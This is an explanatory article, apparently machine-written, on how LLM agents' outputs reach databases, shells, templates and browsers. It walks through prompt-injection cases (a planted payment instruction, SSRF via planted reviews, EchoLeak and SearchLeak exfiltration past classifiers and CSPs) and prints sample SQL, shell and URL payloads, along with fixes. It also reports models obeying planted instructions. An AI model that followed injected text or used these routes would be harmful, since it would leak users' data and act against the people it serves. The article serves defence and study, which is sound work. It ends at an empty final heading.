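# Insecure output handling and hallucination in LLM agents

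## How does a model's output become an action?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. On its own, it cannot open a file, search a database or move money. An LLM agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results, and the model then generates its next proposal. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and businesses connect them to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems.

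An agent's errors can therefore have wider effects than a chatbot's. Sometimes the model generates a figure or a name that appears in no document. Sometimes the agent reads text written by a stranger, and that text steers its output. Even a correct output can do damage if the software that receives it runs part of it as a command.

### One pass through the loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the model's input, parses the output, runs tools and enforces the developer's rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

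A pass begins when the harness assembles the context, all the text the model will receive for one call. In Codex, the context includes general instructions, definitions of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. OpenAI's server arranges these items into one sequence and converts it to tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates more tokens from that sequence, and the server converts them back into text.

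The model's output can be a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured output that names a function to run and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the function `shell` and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model runs nothing itself. It emits a request, and other software performs the operation. The harness reads the function's name and arguments from the output, runs the function, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

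Write cₜ for the context at step t, yₜ for the model's output and rₜ for the result of the tool. Then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + yₜ + rₜ

where the plus sign means "followed by". Nothing drops out. A sentence from an email that the agent read at step 2 is still in the context at step 40, where it can influence a tool call that has nothing to do with the email. The model's own mistakes stay there too, and later outputs build on them. The exception is a very long conversation, which the harness has to shorten to fit the model's limit. In an early version of Codex, as Bolin recounts, a model wrote a summary that then replaced the earlier conversation. An invented figure or a planted sentence could survive that step and lose every sign of where it came from.

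Three terms from software security help describe how data moves through an agent. A source is anything that supplies content to the context, such as the user, a web page, an email or a tool result. A sink is a component where text takes effect, such as a database, a shell or a payment service. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, so data crossing it needs to be checked or restricted.

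The natural place for a check is after the harness parses a tool call and before it runs the function, because ordinary code can still inspect the arguments and block the call. Developers do not always control this step. Anthropic runs the loop for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the developer's application receives anything. Protection can also vary between tools within one agent. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits file and network access, but tools that the user attaches from other suppliers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

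### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, including labels that the harness attaches. In Codex, every item of the initial prompt has a role, and Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. A role only indicates how much weight the content should get. Training has taught the model to respect such labels to some degree, but no separate mechanism inside the model enforces them. The labels can also be coarse. When the developer's code runs a tool, the loop that Anthropic documents returns the result to the model inside a user message. A stranger's email retrieved by a tool therefore arrives in the same kind of message as the user's own request, and only the "tool result" tag on its block distinguishes it.

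Parameterised queries solved a similar problem for databases long ago. The program sends the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by the testing vendor Respan, states that prompts have no clean equivalent. It summarises the list of LLM security risks maintained by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for application security.

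Research on models' internal activations suggests why role labels are unreliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures which speaker a model internally attributes a piece of text to. In ordinary conversation data, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so the data can't show whether the model is responding to the tag or the style. The researchers therefore took passages of web text that contained no instructions and wrapped copies of each passage in five different role tags. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on these copies. Since only the tag varied, the probes could learn only how the model represents a tag.

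They then applied the probes to injected text that imitated another role, and found that the model represented it internally as that role. The text's style, its position, or a bare statement that what follows comes from the user could each produce this effect. The model therefore partly confuses text that sounds like the user with text tagged as the user's, even when the harness labels every item correctly.

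Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data from its outputs. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to model architecture to improve this separation, uses a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second, so a model that ignores it in both gains nothing. The score measures the degree of separation, whereas a parameterised query guarantees it.

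### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company gives an assistant three tools: one reads email, one looks up suppliers in a database, and one makes payments. An employee tells it to pay the invoice in the latest email from a supplier called O'Brien Paper. If all goes well, the assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier's account number, and outputs a payment call with the payee, the account and the amount, €1,480. The email is a source, and the database and the payment service are sinks. A trust boundary runs between the email, which anyone could have written, and the payment service, which acts with the company's authority.

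Now suppose the email gives only an invoice number, and the amount is in an attached PDF that the harness never opened. The payment call has a field for the amount, and the model fills it with €1,840, with no attacker involved. This is a hallucination, meaning output that is invented or that contradicts the facts or the model's own context.

The design of the tool can encourage such an error. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to making a model's output fit a schema (a formal description of the fields and their types), requires developers to mark every field as mandatory, and the model returns a value for each. The guide warns that the model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fill in the fields. Developers can allow the value "null" so that the model can validly report a missing amount, though it may still guess.

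In another version of the story, the amount is right, but the email also includes an instruction for any software that processes it to use a different account from the one on file. The model copies the new account number into the payment call. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing instructions and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OWASP (2023) distinguishes it from direct injection, in which the attacker's own input to the model overrides the developer's instructions. This case is close to ordinary fraud. A sentence that only announced a change of bank would contain no instruction, but it might fool a human clerk as well as the assistant.

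The supplier's name can cause trouble even when the email is honest and the model copies it perfectly. Suppose the lookup tool builds its database command by pasting the name between quotation marks:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien Paper'`

The database reads the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name, fails to parse the rest, and returns an error. A parameterised query would have prevented this. The error message goes into the context like any other tool result, and the model generates its next step from there. It may well skip the lookup and take the account number from the email, without consulting the only independent record of where the money should go.

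An apostrophe breaks the command by accident, but someone who chose the text on purpose could change what the command does. Programmers have known this weakness for decades as SQL injection, after the language of database commands. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, says that many reported cases of prompt injection look like typical injection attacks, except that the vulnerable component receives its input from a model. Its notes, which CVE Find reproduces, compare this to "second-order" SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text without harm but later trusts it because it seems to come from inside the system. A program can wrongly trust a model's output for the same reason.

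### Provenance and truth

The provenance of a value in a tool call, meaning who was able to influence it, is independent of whether the value is correct. The figure of €1,840 is false even though nobody planted it. If the assistant opens the PDF and copies €1,480, it uses a correct figure that came entirely from an outsider. An agent that refused every value from outside could not pay invoices.

The harness can check the amount by comparing it with a purchase order or the invoice itself, and the source of a wrong figure hardly matters for this check. To handle provenance, the harness has to track which sources could have influenced a value and limit what such values can do. Because the context is a single stream, the harness cannot determine which earlier passage produced a given number. A cautious design therefore treats every output generated after the agent has read the email as possibly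 influenced by the email's author, or keeps the email away from the component that chooses actions.

Correct formatting settles neither question, though it can seem reassuring. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode in which the software restricts the model, token by token, to output that fits the tool's schema. In its example, a booking system expects a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might supply the word "two" or the text "2", either of which could crash the booking function. With strict mode, the call always contains the number 2. This makes the call more reliable but does not establish that two people are travelling. OpenAI likewise cautions that output in the right structure can still contain mistakes. Schemas can also set limits, such as a maximum for a number. A ceiling of €5,000 would stop a payment of a million, but it would allow one of €1,840,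 and a check on the number of digits would accept a fraudster's account number as well as the supplier's.

### OWASP's definition

The standard name for the weakness in the supplier lookup is OWASP's term, improper output handling. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before they pass to other components and systems. Validation means checking a value against rules, and sanitisation means removing or neutralising the parts that could do harm. Whoever writes the prompt can control the output, so passing it on unchecked resembles giving users indirect access to functions the developer never opened to them. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user, and to check its responses before back-end functions act on them.

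Insecure output handling is the older name for improper output handling. OWASP used it in *LLM02*, the entry in the list's first edition. The 2025 edition changed "insecure" to "improper" but kept the definition almost word for word. It also added examples, including file paths and email templates that an application builds from model output. Both names remain in use, and the August 2026 edition keeps "improper".

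OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, its term for depending too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of a model's output. The apostrophe is a case of improper output handling, while a person who believes the invented amount is overrelying. In the 2025 edition, the overreliance entry became "Misinformation", which moved the emphasis from the trusting user to the output. According to Respan's summary, in the 2026 edition improper output handling covers unsafe use of output, misinformation covers wrong output, and prompt injection covers the checking of what goes into a model.

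The distinction between inaccurate output and improper output handling works well for a chatbot, where a person reads the answer before any action is taken, but it is less clear for agents. A payment service that accepts an agent's incorrect figure of €1,840 without comparing it to the invoice has both relied on an inaccurate output and failed to validate it. OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling includes an example that involves both problems, in which a coding assistant invents the name of a software package and a developer then looks for the package and installs it.

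## How can model output attack the software that receives it?

The apostrophe in O'Brien broke a database command because the lookup tool had pasted the name into the command's text. Shells, template engines and code interpreters can have the same problem, because each parses a string by its own grammar and acts on the result. If part of the string came from a model, whoever influenced the model may be able to change what the command does.

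In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined how eight classic web vulnerabilities could arise in an application built around a model. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. They cite documented cases for five of the eight, including those involving database queries, shell commands and templates, and constructed the other three by analogy. If they are right, most of the fixes belong in the receiving software, and security engineers have known them for years.

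### Values inside a query

Suppose the supplier lookup from the invoice example receives this name from the model:

`Acme' OR name = 'Zenith`

The tool pastes it between quotation marks, and the database receives

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Acme' OR name = 'Zenith'`

Unlike the O'Brien command, this one is valid, so it causes no error. The apostrophe after Acme closes the quotation, the word OR becomes part of the command, and the database returns two account numbers instead of the one the developer intended. The result here is harmless, but a different string could make the condition match every row in the table.

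A parameterised query keeps the two parts separate:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for the value. The database now searches for a supplier whose name is literally `Acme' OR name = 'Zenith` and finds none. This works whether the string came from an attacker, a model error or an unusual company name.

A parameterised query does not establish that the value is correct or that the person asking may see the record. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. A parameterised query would have fetched the same records. The lookup should have searched only the logged-in customer's orders.

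### When the model writes the whole query

Parameters need a fixed command with gaps for values, but in some applications the model writes the SQL itself. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. LangChain gives the model the user's question and a description of the database tables. It then extracts a query from the model's output, runs it, and returns the rows to the model, which writes the answer.

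In experiments from 2023, researchers built a job site with a chatbot that could read and change everything in its database, and ran each of seven attacks 30 times on GPT-3.5. With LangChain's default prompt, a plain English request was enough to change someone's phone number or list the users table. The resulting queries were well formed, with no stray apostrophes, and parameterising them would not have stopped the attacks because the attacker had chosen the command itself.

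Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. One allowed only SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. The model refused a crude request to ignore this rule, but complied when the attacker's message falsely showed the same forbidden command succeeding earlier. Another rule limited users to their own records, but failed when a user claimed to be someone else. Both attacks worked in every run.

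The last two attacks came through job advertisements stored in the database. One made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no jobs. It worked every time on the chatbot version that ran one query per question, and in 60% of runs on the version that could run several. The other made the multi-query version change a user's email address while answering an unsuspecting visitor's question about job descriptions. The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models. Among the five models that could run both versions reliably, only the email attack gave mixed results. It failed on GPT-4, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but exposed the attack in the answer or got stuck repeating the update.

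Those models are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on models available in April 2026 and had no success with the newer ones, although they did not try to develop stronger prompts. The defences in the 2023 study have aged better, because most of them do not depend on the model's judgement:

- A read-only database role makes the database refuse every change, whatever the query says. It stopped the deletions and the email attack. Pedro and colleagues note that permissions apply to whole tables, so a chatbot that may read the users table may read everyone's row.
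- Query rewriting closes that gap. Ordinary code replaces each sensitive table with a subquery that contains only the current user's rows, so that a request for all email addresses becomes `SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average.
- Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance means the chatbot need not query the users table at all, at the cost of a longer prompt.

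None of these stopped the false report that there were no jobs, because the query was legitimate and the damage happened when the model read the result. Only a second model, which inspected query results for planted instructions, caught that attack. This check added about 0.4 seconds per question, and the researchers consider it a partial defense because an attacker can try to inject instructions into the second model too.

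Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that the application can parse a generated query into a syntax tree, reject destructive operations, and allow only listed tables. A stricter design limits the model to a small query language. On the job site, the model might supply only a city, a minimum salary and a sort order, which ordinary code would turn into a parameterised query. The model could not express a deletion, but users would lose the ability to ask questions the developer had not foreseen, which was the attraction of letting the model write SQL.

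### Shells and templates

A shell reads a line of text and runs the commands in it. Spaces separate arguments, and a semicolon ends one command and begins another. Suppose a tool counts the lines in a file by joining `wc -l` to a file name from the model. If the name is `notes.txt; date`, the shell counts the lines in `notes.txt` and then prints today's date, which the developer never asked for. The tool can avoid this by bypassing the shell and handing the operating system a list of arguments:

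`["wc", "-l", "notes.txt; date"]`

The line counter then looks for a file with that strange name and reports that it does not exist.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rates argument lists as the strongest of three common defences because they remove the point where injection could happen. Allowlists work only if they are complete, and checks on file paths work only if the code runs them after every transformation of the path. Even with an argument list, the receiving program still interprets its arguments, and many programs treat a leading dash as the start of an option.

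Sun and colleagues studied servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call tools. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. It often runs on a developer's own computer, where outsiders cannot reach it directly, so a flaw in it can look unimportant. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a case that the security company Snyk documented in `aws-mcp-server`, which runs commands for Amazon's cloud service. The server had an ordinary bug that let it accept a second command after a semicolon. An attacker could plant an instruction in a file in a code repository. If a developer opened the file in a coding assistant and then asked for a list of storage folders, the model could add the attacker's command to its tool call, which gave the attacker a way to exploit the bug.

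Template engines fill the gaps in a prepared text, such as the name in `Dear {{ name }}`. Jinja2, a template engine for Python programs, evaluates any expression between double braces. If an application passes the model's draft to Jinja2 as a template, `{{ 7 * 7 }}` in the draft becomes 49. Other expressions can reach objects inside the running program and, in some configurations, the operating system. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed each model response straight to Jinja2's rendering function. Their example comes from a 2025 paper by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, who built AgentFuzz, a system that uses LLM agents to look for injection flaws in other agents. A developer can prevent this kind of injection by writing a fixed template and supplying the model's text as a value, so that any braces in the text appear as ordinary characters.

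### Requests from inside the network

A server can often reach addresses that the public cannot, such as an administration page that accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. An outsider who can choose which address the server fetches can reach these addresses through it, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). An agent with a tool for fetching web pages is an obvious target.

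Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this attack on TicketOracle, a concert website they built for the purpose. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any address the model gave it. An administration service on the same machine could list, create and delete users, and accepted requests only from that machine. In four scenarios, the attacker asked the assistant in the chat to probe a network port, to fetch user records, to change data, or to make a "blind" request that changed data but returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker left an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked the assistant about the concert. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models.

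The researchers also wrote a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt blocked the four direct attacks on every model, so the table shows those attacks only under the ordinary prompt. It shows the planted review under both prompts. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

| Model | Port probe | User records | Data change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, strict prompt |
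|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. A company that runs such a site on GPT-5.2 might not notice the flaw until it switches to a cheaper model. Gemini refused every port probe but changed data ten times out of ten, so testing only one type of attack can miss the flaw.

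The figures are imprecise because the ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation, so an early refusal or success could have influenced later ones. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to nearly single words. Successful attacks on Llama rose from six to ten under the strict prompt, but the planted review in that test also claimed that the list of permitted addresses had grown. Since both the defence and the attack changed, the strict prompt may not have caused the increase. The test does show that a model can disregard a list of addresses in its prompt. Enforcing the same list in the fetching tool's code would have stopped Llama every time.

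Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model not supply addresses. It would instead give a concert's identifier, and the application would build the address from that. If a tool has to accept addresses, the code should convert each one to a standard form, compare it with an allowlist, reject internal destinations, and check redirects as well. Network rules can block the server's access to internal services in case this code fails, and an administration page should require a password even for requests from its own machine.

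Patches can fall short if their checks are incomplete. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server that converts web pages to plain formatted text and would fetch pages from the internal network. Its maintainer added a check that allowed only web addresses and refused private ones. A user later pointed out that the check could be bypassed in the same known ways as a similar check in another project.

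Shi and colleagues concluded that developers should put more of the defence into the text the model reads. They rewrote tool descriptions to warn the model about risky arguments, and they had the model reconsider every call before the harness ran it. On 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 56.61% to 0.04%. This is far better than the strict prompt in TicketOracle did with Llama, but it comes from one model. The method also helps when nobody can change the server's code. Before any reconsideration, even descriptions that named the wrong vulnerability cut the rate to 9.89%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. The flaw remains in the server, so an attacker could still reach it through a different model or with a better prompt.

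### Code passed to an interpreter

Queries, shell commands and templates usually mix a developer's code with someone else's data, and the defences work by separating the two. An application that runs model-written Python can't use that separation, because the whole string is code. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by running programs a model writes from users' descriptions. A malicious user could word a problem so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

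Cleaning a model's output before running it gives little protection. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examined a LangChain tool that runs Python from a model. The tool's `sanitize` function removed spaces and the word "python" from the start of the code, along with the backticks around it. These edits make the code run more reliably but don't change what it does.

Many applications don't need to pass model output to an interpreter. A calculator can accept only numbers and arithmetic operators, and a reporting tool can offer a fixed set of functions. Developers should also look for interpreters in less obvious places. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents. The model filled in a structured query plan, and the software passed one field, which held a calculation,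 to a function that evaluates expressions. An attacker who steered the model could use that field to run commands on the host, even though the plan had the expected structure.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) did an early systematic search for this kind of flaw in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. RCE stands for remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, traced paths through a framework's source code from user input to functions that execute code, and they then tried to trigger those paths with prompts. The 2023 version reports 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Seven of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Later papers, including the one by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, cite the figures from the version published in 2024, which are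 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks and 11 CVE numbers. Liu and colleagues also tested 51 finished applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection.

### How many such flaws are there?

Few vulnerabilities in software built around language models come from what a model generates. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) classified 529 known vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and traced 24 of them (4.5%) to generated output that the software failed to validate. Eleven of the 24 led to code or command injection, five to SQL injection, four to file manipulation, three to scripts running in a browser and one to forged server requests.

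Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only vulnerabilities where the attack would be impossible without the model. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities by hand and found 41 that met this test. In 20 of these, the software executed code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven involved generated database queries, seven involved tool calls, four arose when the software displayed the model's output, and three arose when it parsed that output. Slightly over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating, which is unsurprising because so many let an attacker run code.

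The rise from 24 to 41 is not evidence of a trend, because the studies used different definitions and drew on overlapping sources. All these counts also omit undisclosed flaws in private software. Surveys can also classify the same bug differently, some by the attacker's method and others by the developer's mistake. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's risks to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses and places SQL, command and code injection under prompt injection. Under improper output handling, it lists only faulty output encoding and the unsafe loading of stored objects.

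Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to find vulnerabilities in MCP servers that a prompt to an agent can trigger. It first analyses a server's source code for paths along which a tool's arguments reach a dangerous function without a check. A language model then writes prompts meant to make an agent call that tool with a hostile argument. The system runs each prompt on a real agent, checks whether the argument arrives, and revises the prompt. Across 39,884 MCP server repositories, it found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, counting only those for which a prompt produced a visible effect. Of these, 67 had CVE numbers by the time of the paper.

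The agents in these tests sometimes changed arguments before passing them on. In one case, the model kept escaping the quotation marks and semicolons in a file path, which made the path harmless. VIPER-MCP reworded the prompt over several rounds until the model passed the path on intact, and the eighth round produced a visible effect. In another case, the model replaced a suspicious project number with a normal one. Such changes offer some accidental protection, but VIPER-MCP's search overcame them in both cases.

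On a benchmark of 130 vulnerable and 130 clean servers, VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of the vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms. The miss rate is too favorable because 67 of the vulnerable servers came from the system's own discoveries. The 106 findings are also not an estimate of how many servers are unsafe. The system looks for command injection, forged requests and escapes from a permitted folder, but not for SQL or code injection.

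*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher yield, with 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, 302 of which needed several tools in sequence. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they execute a stranger's code. The two studies' yields differ partly because Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands, whereas Wu and colleagues include code-execution tools among the places where an attack can end.

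Vulnerabilities take longer to fix than to find. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, 27 of them command injections. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code and arrived 37 days after disclosure, and 4 of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable. Automated repair is not yet reliable. Ma and colleagues tested five repair agents with four models each, and 16 of the 20 combinations fixed no cases in at least one category. An agent can always block an injection by breaking the feature, so a patch has to pass both security and functional tests. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two.

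### Treating model output like user input

OWASP's advice to treat the model like any other user addresses many of these attacks. Web developers already know not to paste a visitor's text into a query, a shell command or a template, and the same precaution protects programs that receive text from a model. Following it would have prevented the flaws in the supplier lookup, the Amazon server and the Jinja2 application.

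The rule doesn't specify which user the model should be treated as. Treating it as the logged-in user sometimes gives it too much trust. Suppose the job site lets people change their own email addresses through the chatbot. A visitor asks about vacancies, and a planted advertisement makes the model change that visitor's address. If the harness treats the call as the visitor's own input, the call passes every check because the visitor has the right to make the change, even though the advertiser doesn't. Once an agent has read a stranger's text, its output deserves no more trust than the stranger would get, at least for actions that matter. Web forms rarely have this problem because the text normally comes from the person who submits it.

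The rule also gives little guidance when running generated text is the purpose of the product. A strict reading would forbid coding agents, because no sensible website lets visitors run Python on its server with full privileges. A loose reading would apply the usual input checks, but these detect code where data should be, and a coding agent's output is meant to be code. A command that deletes a folder may be what the user wanted. The harness can still use argument lists in its own tools and block a few commands that no task requires. Beyond that, safety depends on which files, credentials and network addresses the generated code can reach.

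## What can go wrong when an answer is only displayed?

A chatbot without tools can't query a database or run a shell command, but its answers can still do harm because the program that displays them also interprets them. A browser turns HTML into a page, loads the images it names and runs its scripts. A terminal, the text window in which many coding agents run, changes colours, moves the cursor and sometimes writes to the clipboard when it receives certain characters. Browsers and terminals are therefore sinks too, and they often act on an answer before the user has read it.

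OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling already covered scripts in a browser. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition adds terminals and code editors that interpret control sequences, and clients that automatically fetch resources named in a model's output. The entry still fell from fifth place to tenth, which Invicti says is because the risks above it became more urgent.

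### Scripts in an answer

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a web page, and another person's browser runs it. The browser treats the script as part of the site, so the script can usually do whatever the logged-in user can do there. Chat interfaces are at risk because they turn a model's answer into HTML, and the answer may already contain HTML.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat interface in which the attacker's prompt asked the model to decode an encoded string. The decoded text was HTML with a script that read the user's login token, and the interface rendered it as part of the page. A filter that searched the prompt for HTML tags would have found none, because the HTML first appeared in the output. If an application saves such an answer in a ticket, a report or a chat history, the script can also run in the browser of someone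 who never used the model.

The security company Quarkslab found a similar weakness in a customer's production system and later reproduced it in a mock medical assistant. The testers got the assistant to include a script in its answer, but at first the script ran only in their own browser. Each conversation had a predictable address, and the server didn't check who was requesting it. If an administrator opened a link to the testers' conversation, the script ran in the administrator's session. Because the site had not set the flag that hides cookies from scripts, the script could then copy the session cookie, which the testers could use to take over the platform.

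Quarkslab's main recommendation was to treat the model as untrusted and to validate and encode every response. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning. The browser receives `<b>Paid</b>` as `&lt;b&gt;Paid&lt;/b&gt;`, so the reader sees the tags instead of bold text. OWASP advises developers to choose the encoding based on where the text will appear. For example, HTML encoding does not make a link safe if its address begins with `javascript:`, because the browser may run the rest of the address as code when someone clicks the link.

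Encoding everything would also remove formatting that users want. An HTML sanitiser instead parses the HTML and keeps only permitted tags and attributes. It should run after the software has converted the answer to HTML, since a later conversion could bring back something the sanitiser removed. Sanitisers often keep links and images, which contain no script but can still send data to a stranger.

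A content security policy (CSP) adds a barrier in case encoding or sanitising fails. The site sends the policy with the page, and the browser enforces its rules about which scripts may run and which hosts may supply images. For instance, the rule `img-src 'self'` allows only images from the site's own origin. Quarkslab's script could run partly because the site lacked a proper policy. But a CSP doesn't normally stop a user from following a link, and its protection against leaks through images depends on which hosts it permits.

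### Images and links that carry data

Suppose an employee asks the payments assistant to summarise an email from O'Brien Paper. A hidden instruction in the email makes the model end its summary with a logo from this address:

`https://images.example/logo.png?amount=1480`

To display the logo, the browser requests the address, and the server can record the whole address, including the amount. The image doesn't have to exist, and the user may notice only a broken picture. A link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it.

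Willison (2025) notes that researchers had seen this kind of leak in a dozen products before EchoLeak, and names three conditions for it: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A chat window that loads images meets the third condition even if the assistant has no tool for sending data.

One of the earlier cases also involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found in a link, written in invisible characters. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

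### EchoLeak

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim used a single email to get data out of Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's data. Copilot could search a user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees could question it, but anyone could add text to a mailbox it searched by emailing an employee.

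Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model. The email got past it because its instructions read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot retrieves material relevant to the user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave. When Copilot retrieved part of it to answer an ordinary question, the outsider's text entered the same context as the company's documents. The email's instructions were to put the most sensitive information in that context into a web address.

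Copilot couldn't send an email itself, so the researchers had to get the data out through the displayed answer. Microsoft had anticipated this and made Copilot remove external links and images from its answers. But the filter missed some ways of writing them in Markdown, the simple notation that many chat interfaces use for formatting, and the interface still rendered those. A link could therefore leak data if the user clicked it. An image would have leaked data without a click, but the CSP blocked it because the researchers' server was not on the list of permitted hosts.

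The list included Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch other addresses on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams fetched an address on the researchers' server that contained the stolen data. A CSP controls which hosts the browser contacts, but not the requests those hosts then make. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

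Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the victim only had to use Copilot normally, although they did have to ask a question that retrieved the email.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public documents, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Copilot now strips the overlooked forms of links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Those options address more of the attack chain, but Copilot may then miss an email the user needs.

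Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

### SearchLeak

A year later, another attack on Copilot got data out in a similar way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, CVE-2026-42824, that Microsoft has since patched. The attacker put instructions in the search text of a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot followed them, so one click could make it search the user's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Some email titles contain login codes.

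Microsoft's safeguard wrapped each answer in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text. But it added the code block only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser rendered the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The CSP should still have stopped the request from reaching the attacker, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's servers sent the title to the attacker.

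Bing was already on the list of permitted hosts that Ravia published in 2025. Checking every host on that list for services that fetch an address the requester supplies could have exposed this route. Varonis recommends such a review, along with sanitising output as it is rendered. For a streamed answer, that means cleaning each piece before the browser receives it.

### Closing the way out

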